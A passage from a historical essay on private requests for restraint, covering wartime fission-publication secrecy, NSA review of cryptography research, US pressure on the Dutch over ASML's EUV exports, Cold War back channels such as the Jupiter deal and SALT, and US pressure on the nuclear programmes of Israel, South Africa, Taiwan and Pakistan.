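Breit's plan closely resembled the one Joliot had rejected, including the protection for an author's priority, so the terms alone can't explain why it worked. Unlike the earlier plan, it had a respected institution behind it, and Breit needed the consent of a few editors rather than every laboratory. The military situation had also changed. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told him that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. France was collapsing, which also meant that physicists in Paris could no longer influence the decision.

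### Silence as a signal

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped to discover spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits on its own. When he later found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals, he concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

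A calculation with invented numbers shows why silence can be so informative. Suppose Flerov had started out thinking that a secret project was only 10% likely. If there was one, he would expect the journals to go silent with 90% probability, and if there wasn't, with 5% probability. Once he sees the silence, the chance of a project becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

or 67%. But physicists in wartime have other work, so journals may thin out anyway. If Flerov thought that equally empty journals were 50% likely without a secret project, the same calculation would give only 17%. A censor who wants to avoid attention should therefore keep some harmless papers flowing and make the gap look like part of a general decline. This is hard to reconcile with a complete ban, and a careless author like those at Berkeley can defeat anything short of one.

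The Americans censored themselves openly. While Berkeley's large cyclotron was still half-built, TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications. It also reported that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

Flerov's letter may not have changed much by itself. Soviet intelligence had also obtained the Maud Report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and the reviewer thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have moved Stalin. Publication had also helped the Soviet scientists. In February 1941 Maslov, relying largely on papers published abroad, told the Soviet defence commissar in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy* that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible. Withholding papers was still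 worthwhile for the physicists who did it, because Flerov could infer from the silence that Americans were working on something but not how carbon behaves in a reactor.

### The NSA and the cryptographers

Almost forty years later, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, wanted something similar from mathematicians. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. Foreign governments could use published research like this to improve their codes, which would make the NSA's work harder.

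In 1977 an NSA employee named Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that papers at a forthcoming symposium might violate arms-export law. The letter looked like an official warning, and the engineers had no way to tell whether it was one. The IEEE went ahead, and the government took no action. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the authors would have their universities' legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

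The legal threat had some basis. Export rules covered technical data as well as equipment, so an American who presented such data to foreigners at an open meeting could in theory be exporting it. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that neither the rules on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented him from publishing, which left the arms-export law as the only likely obstacle.

Hellman had tried to cooperate. He had asked the NSA's staff which areas of research he should avoid, but they wouldn't tell him. A list of those areas would itself have revealed what worried the agency. Szilard could name the one number he wanted to protect, but the NSA was in effect asking researchers to avoid subjects it refused to identify.

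The government also tried secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. The following year Davida received an order that threatened him with prosecution if he disclosed the invention. Another order covered a voice scrambler developed by inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused protests, and the government withdrew them within months.

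Inman then sought an agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could ignore. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraints would harm research and that the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

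Landau wrote in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that mathematicians had been free from restraint until the NSA asked for and received this agreement. She also wrote that the agency was seeking to fund mathematical research that scientists had submitted to the civilian National Science Foundation. A researcher who depends on an agency's grants will find its requests harder to refuse. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) listed review clauses in government research contracts among the causes of conflict between the agency and academic cryptographers.

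Voluntary review was weak because it took up authors' time with no obvious benefit to them, foreign researchers had no reason to take part, and businesses increasingly wanted strong encryption to protect their own data. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, wanted to publish new ciphers, and the company sent his paper to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox complied. But a copy had already gone out for comment, and John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained it and posted it on the internet.

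Breit's committee and the NSA both ran voluntary review before publication. But Breit's reviewers were physicists who also had papers to withhold, and they could explain the danger to an author. The NSA could explain much less, and it was judging research that might make its own work harder. It also lacked an emergency like that of June 1940. A more open or more neutral reviewer might have persuaded more cryptographers to keep cooperating, but probably not for long in a field with so much commercial demand.

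### Washington, The Hague and ASML

The United States wanted to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, and the Dutch company ASML is their only maker. Lithography machines use light to print the patterns of a chip on silicon, and light of a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of up to 248 nanometres, or 193 in the more advanced models.

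In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could require a licence for a foreign product if American components made up more than 25% of its value, but the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American components fell below that threshold.

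The Americans therefore had to ask the Dutch to stop the sale. They held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials, and Defense Department staff explained the security risks. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo privately urged the prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. In public, he said that allies should do nothing to endanger shared security, without mentioning chip equipment. On 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, a deputy national security adviser raised the matter again and Rutte received a classified intelligence report on the likely consequences of the sale.

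ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, but it did not grant one. The White House meeting therefore can't be why the first licence went unused, though it may have influenced the decision not to renew. Reuters wrote that the pressure "appears to have worked".

The expired licence made it easy for the Dutch government to comply, because it didn't have to announce a ban or cancel a contract. It could say that it never discussed individual licences, and ASML could say that it was still waiting for an answer. The delay became public in November 2019. The American campaign became public in January 2020, more than a year after it began. DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) reported on 17 January that the ambassador had acknowledged the effort to discourage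 such exports, which meant the United States could no longer plausibly deny it.

WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block ‘sensitive technology’ exports to China* (2020) described China lobbying the Dutch for the sale while the United States lobbied against it. Refusing the licence cost ASML less than it might have, because the company could still ship older machines to China and expected its sales there to grow. The Commerce Department was also considering a lower threshold than 25%, so Rutte could reasonably suspect that Washington would soon be able to block such sales without him.

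### From a request to a rule

Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributed the halt in EUV sales to American rules imposed in 2019. Reuters' more detailed account contradicts this, reporting that officials turned to persuasion because they had no rule that applied.

Formal rules came later and covered older equipment. In June 2023 the Netherlands announced that exporters would need licences for the more advanced DUV machines from September. ASML could continue some deliveries under existing licences until the end of the year, which gave Chinese customers good reason to buy early. US officials reportedly asked ASML to cancel some of the remaining shipments weeks before the deadline, and on 1 January 2024 the company disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence. In April, according to Fortune, the Biden administration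 was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese firms already owned. US efforts had begun with a single machine and now extended to limiting the use of equipment sold years earlier, and current US chip controls go further.

Szilard asked fellow researchers to restrain themselves, whereas Washington asked the Dutch government to restrain ASML so that China would fall behind. China had not agreed to the restriction and had every reason to work around it. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made without EUV. SMIC could do this by exposing the same layer several times with DUV light, which takes longer, costs more and tends to produce more defective chips. Chinese firms also bought so many of the machines still on sale that China accounted for over a third of ASML's revenue in 2024. In December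 2025 news reports described a Chinese prototype of an EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, ten years after the Dutch granted ASML's original licence.

### What separated success from failure

| | Szilard, 1939 | Breit, 1940 | NSA review, 1981 | EUV machine, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Refugee physicists | A National Research Council subcommittee | An intelligence agency, through a study group | Senior US officials |
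| For what | Delay papers on fission neutrons | Submit fission papers for review | Submit cryptography papers for review | Withhold an export licence |
| Leverage | Almost none | Control over publication, through editors | Grants; export law in the background | The alliance; possible new US rules |
| Private? | Yes, during the effort | Partly; the press reported wartime censorship | No | For more than a year |
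| Response | Most agreed; Paris refused | Editors complied | Some cooperation, which faded | The Dutch did not renew |

Joliot could defeat Szilard's plan for secrecy because he could make the same discovery himself. His refusal to withhold his results left the other scientists no reason to withhold theirs. The United States did not face this problem with EUV machines because only ASML made them. When it moved to restrict DUV machines, it also needed Japan's cooperation because Nikon made competing equipment there. Japan introduced its own export controls in July 2023.

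A trusted body can partly make up for the lack of a monopoly. Breit's committee gave each author some assurance that others were also holding back, which Joliot had not received. But the committee worked only within the United States, in a field where nearly all the important papers passed through one editor's office. It had no counterpart in Moscow or Berlin and didn't need one, because it was trying to keep information from those governments rather than secure their cooperation.

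Szilard and the NSA couldn't stop a physicist or cryptographer who decided to publish anyway, but ASML couldn't legally ship its machine without a licence from the Dutch government. Once Rutte's government was persuaded, it only had to withhold the licence, and the company's own views hardly mattered. The control applied only in the Netherlands, however, so it couldn't stop Chinese engineers from trying to build a replacement.

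## Private dealings between the nuclear powers, 1962 to 1972

American requests carried weight in The Hague because the Netherlands depended on the United States for its security, but the Soviet Union had no such dependence. In October 1962 it had about 3,000 nuclear weapons to the United States' 27,000, according to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (2012), but it could have launched about 250 of them in a first salvo. Neither Washington nor Moscow could safely force the other to disarm, so each had to find terms the other would accept.

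### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev implied in a letter that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey. If Kennedy had openly agreed, his NATO allies would have seen it as giving in to blackmail.

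That evening the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. According to *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy offered the promise not to invade. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but needed four or five months to go through NATO's procedures and could say nothing about it in public. Kennedy asked for an answer the next day, calling this "a request, and not an ultimatum", although he had just told Dobrynin that the United States would bomb the bases if it had to. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on the radio the following morning.

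Robert Kennedy gave a different account to the secretary of state in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962). He wrote that he had ruled out any "quid pro quo" over Turkey. He also wrote that he had told Dobrynin time would resolve the matter and had mentioned four or five months, but someone crossed out that sentence by hand. Dobrynin's version is more believable. According to the National Security Archive, Theodore Sorensen, a White House aide who edited Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*, admitted in 1989 that he had cut a "very explicit" reference to the deal.

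Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing by sending the president a letter that linked the missiles in Cuba with those in Turkey. Robert Kennedy handed it back on 30 October. In his *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reported that Kennedy feared such a letter might surface one day and ruin his political career. Kennedy offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some troops from Thailand. Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought refusing would only weaken the assurance. Kennedy wrote in the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he returned the letter because it was misleading and there could never be a deal.

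Khrushchev therefore had no signed American document to show anyone. However, Kennedy's fear of exposure made the offer more believable, as Yarhi-Milo's argument about secret assurances would suggest. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later wrote that any Soviet reference to the assurance would have cancelled it.

### Keeping a promise without admitting to it

The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the offer. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) explains the delay. The Turkish military was reluctant, and American officials could not explain their hurry. They presented the removal as modernisation, with Polaris submarines replacing the vulnerable Jupiters. They also promised earlier delivery of fighter-bombers, reversed planned cuts in military aid and sent a submarine to visit Izmir.

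Washington withdrew the Jupiters in Italy as well, partly to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, so a secret promise about 15 missiles led to the removal of 45. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put his department's chief lawyer in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why. The Air Force, which also knew nothing of the deal, had orders to make the dismantled missiles "unidentifiable". The State Department did not want officials to help photographers, but it advised Italy and Turkey not to block the photographers' view of the departing trucks, since that would look mysterious. Only the connection with Cuba had to stay hidden, so Moscow could see without sending an inspector that Kennedy had kept his word.

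Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew about the deal, several more than Robert Kennedy had admitted to Dobrynin. None of them leaked it, but many people guessed. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, found in January 1963 that almost everyone he spoke to in Rome suspected an agreement, and some cited the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles as a clue. When the Italian prime minister asked President Kennedy and McNamara directly, both denied it. McNamara and Rusk also denied it to Congress.

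An article in Slate (2012) argued that the United States gave up no military capability by trading away its Jupiter missiles, but General Lauris Norstad, the departing commander of American forces in Europe, objected at the time that fewer targets would be covered. Kennedy had already wanted the Jupiters removed, which made them unusually easy to give up.

### What the secrecy taught

Within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast, Kennedy gave his three living predecessors a false account of how the crisis had ended, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. The official story was that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had backed down. Bundy, who was in the room when Kennedy approved the offer, told the Harvard Club of Boston the next spring that the crisis had "extraordinary pedagogical importance", according to Commentary's *The Missiles of October*.

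Lyndon Johnson, who became president in November 1963, was not among the nine who knew that Kennedy's famous victory included a concession. Bernstein asks whether Johnson would have negotiated more flexibly over Vietnam if he had known. Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in Gelb and Gwertzman's *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the myth of a victory without concessions made it harder for later presidents to do what common sense required. Sestanovich (2012) disputes this in *Of Myths and Missiles*.

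The Vietnam argument is hard to test. Johnson had attended meetings during the crisis and suggested how to persuade the Turks to accept a missile swap, so he knew that Kennedy had considered a compromise. He also had other reasons to fear looking weak. It is easier to show that the false account misled anyone looking for a method. An official who studied the crisis in 1965 would have seen a threat followed by a retreat, and might have concluded that a threat would be enough against the next adversary.

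Some of Kennedy's former advisers later defended the secrecy in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. They acknowledged the assurance but denied that it was a "deal". They thought a secret assurance was justified if a government could keep its word and had no other way to avoid grave damage to its legitimate interests. Their test leaves out the harm to successors who inherit the cover story and the effect on the recipient. Khrushchev could tell his colleagues about the Jupiters but couldn't cite the missiles publicly in his own defense, and those colleagues removed him two years later.

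### Asking a rival to restrain someone else

In 1963 neither Washington nor Moscow wanted China to have a nuclear bomb. In a State Department intelligence report, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) judged that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed it. The American government had considered preventing it by force. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting on 21 June about the coming test ban talks in his diary. The government's published version of the entry left out a passage on an "accidental drop", which Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) restored. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, the Defense Department wanted the American envoy, Averell Harriman, to press for an agreement against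 the spread of nuclear weapons, backed by inducements and sanctions.

Harriman met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, when he asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. When Harriman raised China again, Khrushchev said that exploding a bomb was very different from building an arsenal, which so far only the two superpowers had been able to afford.

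It didn't help that fifteen people were in the room. Khrushchev joked that Harriman wanted him expelled from the Communist Party, because people could say that a capitalist supported his views. He had a serious reason to avoid that impression, since he was competing with Mao Zedong for leadership of the communist movement and Mao's supporters already accused him of being too friendly with the West.

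Kennedy then instructed Harriman to raise the subject privately and find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Harriman reported in his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had kept trying without success. He had begun to think that Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban to isolate Mao's China by persuading nearly every other country to sign. A public treaty let Khrushchev put pressure on China without conspiring with the United States. Harriman also worried that pressing for wider limits on the spread of weapons would raise the issue of American nuclear weapons in Europe. The test ban went ahead, but China refused to join and exploded its first bomb in October 1964.

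Five years later the Soviet side raised the question, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969 and again in August. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a State Department specialist on Indochina. Davydov asked what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. An informal question from a junior diplomat did not commit Moscow to anything, and the Americans could not tell whether he was conveying a plan, testing their reaction or trying to frighten Peking.

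President Richard Nixon had already decided that a Soviet defeat of China would harm American interests, and he was looking for a way to improve relations with Peking. Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, worried that silence could look like consent, and that Moscow might use its approaches to suggest that Washington was secretly collaborating. By the end of August American newspapers were reporting that the Soviet Union had sounded out other communist governments about a strike. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel became a major war. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Peking airport six days later, and no strike followed. American disapproval may have contributed, but Moscow already had reason enough to fear a war with China.

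Both approaches failed partly because the asker offered the recipient very little. Khrushchev would have damaged his standing among communists for a benefit he thought was years away, while Nixon would have lost a possible partner against the Soviet Union. A request about a third country is also hard to keep secret, because the government that receives it can win that country's gratitude by revealing it. The Jupiter deal, by contrast, would have hurt both Kennedy and Khrushchev if it had come out. Proposing to destroy another country's reactors is especially risky, because that country can disperse or defend them if it learns of the plan.

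### Parallel cuts, April 1964

The two governments had more success when each restrained itself. In January 1964 Johnson announced that the United States would cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and close four reactors that made plutonium. He encouraged Khrushchev to do something similar, and the two leaders discussed it in private letters over the following months. They agreed that each would announce his own decision, and they coordinated the timing without ever drafting a treaty.

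Both announcements came out on 20 April. Johnson ordered a further cut in enriched uranium production over four years. Together with earlier cuts, this would reduce production of enriched uranium by 40% and of plutonium by 20%. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop building two large plutonium reactors, "substantially" reduce production of uranium-235 for weapons over several years, and use more of its nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Britain's prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, told Parliament the next day that his country was already ending its production of plutonium for weapons.

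This was close to the reciprocal restraint that Schelling had described. The private letters removed some of the guesswork, and the public statements gave both leaders a reason not to break their word. But nobody had the right to inspect anything. American satellites might have spotted continued work on a large reactor, but an enrichment plant looks much the same from above whether it makes material for bombs or for power stations. Khrushchev had also given no figure for uranium, so even an inspector with full access could not have said whether the cut was substantial enough.

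The cuts were also modest, since a country that cuts production by 40% still adds to its stockpile each year, at 60% of the old rate. Johnson said openly that American production had been running ahead of need, and later in 1964 the United States stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons altogether. He got a Soviet promise in return for giving up something he no longer wanted. The promise depended on Khrushchev keeping his position, and he lost power that October.

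### The back channel on strategic arms

Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin in 1962 that his "solitary diplomacy" might be useful again. In February 1969 Nixon set up a more permanent channel by asking Dobrynin, who was still ambassador, to take sensitive matters directly to Kissinger. Official talks on limiting strategic weapons (SALT) began that November, with Gerard Smith leading the American delegation.

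The talks stalled over what to limit first. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly and the United States was not. From January 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin privately worked on a compromise. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement that year and agree on some limits on offensive weapons along with it.

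Neither side had fully given way, and the official delegations could return to work with a clear task. They might have reached the same compromise eventually, but a delegation bound by instructions from several departments would have found it hard to offer the trade. A year later, on 26 May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years.

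Smith learned of the May 1971 bargain only when it was nearly ready to announce. Earlier that month Vladimir Semenov, his Soviet counterpart, had suggested similar ideas to him, and Smith had no way of knowing that Kissinger was already negotiating them. The Soviet Union benefited most from being able to compare the two channels, because its negotiators knew more about Kissinger's talks than Smith did.

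Kissinger, working without the delegation's experts, also left the question of submarine-launched missiles unsettled. When Dobrynin asked whether the freeze would cover them, Kissinger indicated that the United States could accept either answer. Smith's delegation and the American military wanted them included because the Soviet Union was building missile submarines rapidly. American negotiators then spent much of the next year trying to get them included. In April 1972, during a secret visit by Kissinger to Moscow, Brezhnev accepted a high limit of 950 missiles on 62 modern submarines, against 710 on 44 for the United States.

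These unequal numbers made the agreement harder to defend at home. The United States had more bombers and better technology, which the freeze did not cover, but Senator Henry Jackson focused on the missiles. Congress approved the agreement together with his amendment, which asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. Nixon had also privately assured Brezhnev that the United States would not use its right to build up from 41 submarines to 44 during the five years. The navy had no plans to build the extra submarines in that time, so Nixon gave up very little, but Congress wasn't told about the assurance, and its discovery in 1974 added to suspicions about what else Kissinger had promised.

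### Why multiple warheads escaped

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had first tested multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) in 1968, which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The Minuteman III carried three warheads, and the United States eventually placed it in 550 silos. Those silos could then hold 1,650 warheads instead of 550.

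Satellite photographs showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Flight tests were easier to observe, so the best time for a ban was before either country had finished testing. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed banning the testing and deployment of missiles with multiple warheads, with inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had long refused. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. This would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and Washington could not have checked whether factories were making the warheads. Each side could expect the other to reject its proposal. The first Minuteman IIIs, which carried multiple warheads, entered service that June.

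The proposals to ban MIRVs first failed in the official talks, and Kissinger and Dobrynin didn't revive them in the back channel when they had the chance. The United States didn't want to give up its lead, and the Soviet Union didn't want a ban that would preserve it. The lead was short-lived, because the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and its larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads than the American ones. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

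### What equals could obtain

Private contacts between Washington and Moscow worked best when each leader could point to something he had received. Khrushchev got the Jupiters removed and a promise not to invade Cuba. Johnson got a matching announcement. In 1972 the Soviet Union secured limits on American missile defences, and the United States secured a ceiling on a Soviet build-up that it was not trying to match. The concessions were also fairly easy to make, since they involved obsolete missiles, surplus production and weapons that the side giving them up wasn't about to build.

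Neither government persuaded the other to give up an important advantage without offering something in return. A private channel let the leaders bargain out of public view, but it couldn't make a bad deal attractive. If Kissinger had wanted to stop MIRVs in 1970, he would have had to offer American restraint while the United States was still ahead, and persuade the American military to accept it before the Soviet Union had anything comparable to give up.

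## Private pressure on nuclear programmes, 1963 to 2013

Washington privately asked Israel, Taiwan and Pakistan to hold back their nuclear programmes. All three depended to some degree on American support, which the United States could threaten to withdraw. It could not do this to the Soviet Union, which received no American weapons or aid. Taiwan eventually gave up its programme, after breaking earlier promises. Israel and Pakistan gave assurances but continued their programmes.

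### Visits to Dimona

In April 1963 President Kennedy privately asked Israel to let American scientists inspect its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, twice a year. American intelligence had estimated that at full power the reactor could make enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Israel could get the best material for weapons by removing the fuel every six months, so less frequent visits might miss a removal. Kennedy's main aim was to halt the programme, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the letters and the American papers behind them. But it was easier to demand access than a halt from a friendly government that insisted its reactor was peaceful.

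Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion avoided answering. He put off the discussion until after Passover, then wrote to Kennedy about the danger of another Holocaust and asked for security guarantees. Kennedy thought that an open guarantee would damage American relations with the Arab states. Robert Komer, a member of his staff, believed that Israel would go ahead with a nuclear programme unless it got a guarantee. Kennedy was asking Israel to give up its protection of last resort and offering little in exchange. A better offer might have failed too, because Ben-Gurion had said that no guarantee or alliance was enough without Israel's own strength.

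In May Kennedy wrote that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if his government could not get "reliable information" about Dimona. He repeated the warning in a June letter that set detailed conditions for the visits, but Ben-Gurion resigned before the ambassador could deliver it. His successor, Levi Eshkol, received almost the same letter less than ten days after taking office, and many of his advisers read it as an ultimatum. Kennedy's only leverage was the American relationship with Israel since, according to the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange*, Israel had violated no law or agreement and the United States had not helped to build the reactor.

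Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. He agreed in principle to regular visits, but not to two a year or to an early date. He also asked Washington not to tell Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, what the visitors found. Kennedy agreed in a reply reprinted in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*. Ben-Gurion had already told the American ambassador that Israel benefited if Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured" about its nuclear work. *Kennedy Ben-Gurion and Dimona* (Cohen and Burr, 2019) recounts that the public in both countries knew nothing about the dispute.

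American scientists went to Dimona once a year from 1964 to 1969. An Atomic Energy Commission official had warned that visitors without access to the plant's records could not account for the nuclear material, and so could not rule out military use. American intelligence also didn't know whether Israel had a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Israel became able to build nuclear weapons during the 1960s, and the visits seem to have slowed it very little.

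President Nixon ended the visits. On 26 September 1969 he met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone, and neither government has published a record of what they agreed. Historians have inferred from other documents that Israel agreed not to test a nuclear weapon or admit to having one. They think the United States agreed in return to stop demanding inspections and pressing Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nixon's officials had considered withholding the Phantom fighters that Israel had bought, but he let deliveries begin that month.

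In 1963 Kennedy unexpectedly questioned Shimon Peres, then Israel's deputy defence minister, who improvised the answer that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region. In 1968 Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested to American officials that a country had not introduced a weapon if it had neither tested nor announced it. On that reading Israel could keep its nuclear weapons without breaking its promise, and Washington could avoid a public quarrel with an ally.

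### A test site in the Kalahari

In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. Soviet satellites had photographed the site. Moscow had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, so it turned to governments that had some influence there. American satellites soon confirmed the report. The Soviet government also went public with the accusation within days, which made it embarrassing for Washington to do nothing.

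The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa. France had particular leverage because French companies were building South Africa's first nuclear power station. On 23 August President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to carry out a test and had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives. Prime Minister John Vorster later said he was not aware of having promised Carter anything.

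South Africa abandoned the test but continued the programme, and had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the government was preparing to give up apartheid. After the programme became public in 1993, South African officials said that the test Vorster gave up in 1977 would have been a rehearsal, using a device without its highly enriched uranium because the country had not yet made enough. The four governments could observe a test site by satellite but not the work inside a laboratory, and they obtained restraint only at the test site.

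### Taiwan's reactor

Taiwan bought weapons and nuclear fuel from the United States and relied on it for protection against China. Its most likely route to a bomb was through the plutonium in spent fuel from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was secretly working on reprocessing, the chemical separation of that plutonium. Under pressure, Taiwan promised in September not to reprocess spent fuel. American experts visited and remained suspicious, and in 1977 the United States demanded wider limits. Taiwan temporarily shut the reactor and gave up the work that most worried the Americans.

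Some of the work resumed in the 1980s. The United States learned of it from Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been reporting to the CIA for years. In January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later. American officials then demanded that the new government under Lee Teng-hui close the reactor permanently, and it agreed. The American press reported the demand in March.

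Taiwan's earlier pledges had failed because it could resume small-scale laboratory work without outsiders noticing. In 1988 Washington asked Taiwan to close the reactor, which was much easier to verify than an end to laboratory experiments.

### A limit of 5% in Pakistan

Pakistan's main route to a bomb was uranium enrichment. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment removes the others. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to 5% uranium-235, while bombs normally use about 90%. The 5% level looks a long way from a bomb, but most of the unwanted atoms have gone by then. Starting with a thousand atoms and ignoring losses:

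| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 140 | 860 |
| 20% | 35 | 965 |
| 60% | 12 | 988 |
| 90% | 8 | 992 |

The atom count is only a rough guide to the effort, but it explains why a 5% limit offers little protection unless someone would quickly notice a country exceeding it.

In July 1982 President Ronald Reagan secretly sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told him that the United States had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's nuclear purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Reagan also warned Zia that year that Pakistan would lose its American aid, a package worth $3.2 billion over six years, if it assembled or tested a nuclear device. In the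 summer of 1984 Zia told the American ambassador that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a promise the United States wanted in writing.

*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) contains papers from the government's internal argument over the letter. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to tell Zia plainly that exceeding 5% would end the aid. He feared that vaguer language would mislead Zia, since Congress would cut off the aid in any case. The State Department preferred softer wording. In his letter of 12 September, Reagan wrote that exceeding 5% "would have the same significance" as the steps he had already warned about. A careful reader could find a threat there, but the ambassador's talking points mentioned no penalty.

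Zia replied to Reagan in November 1984 that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device. He did not mention the 5% limit on uranium enrichment that Reagan had requested, and he doubted the value of unilateral gestures while India refused mutual inspections. News of Reagan's letter had already leaked to the Wall Street Journal, about six weeks after he wrote it. American officials considered delaying a sale of Sidewinder missiles until Zia gave a better answer. In March 1985 the administration told Congress that it would supply 500 of them.

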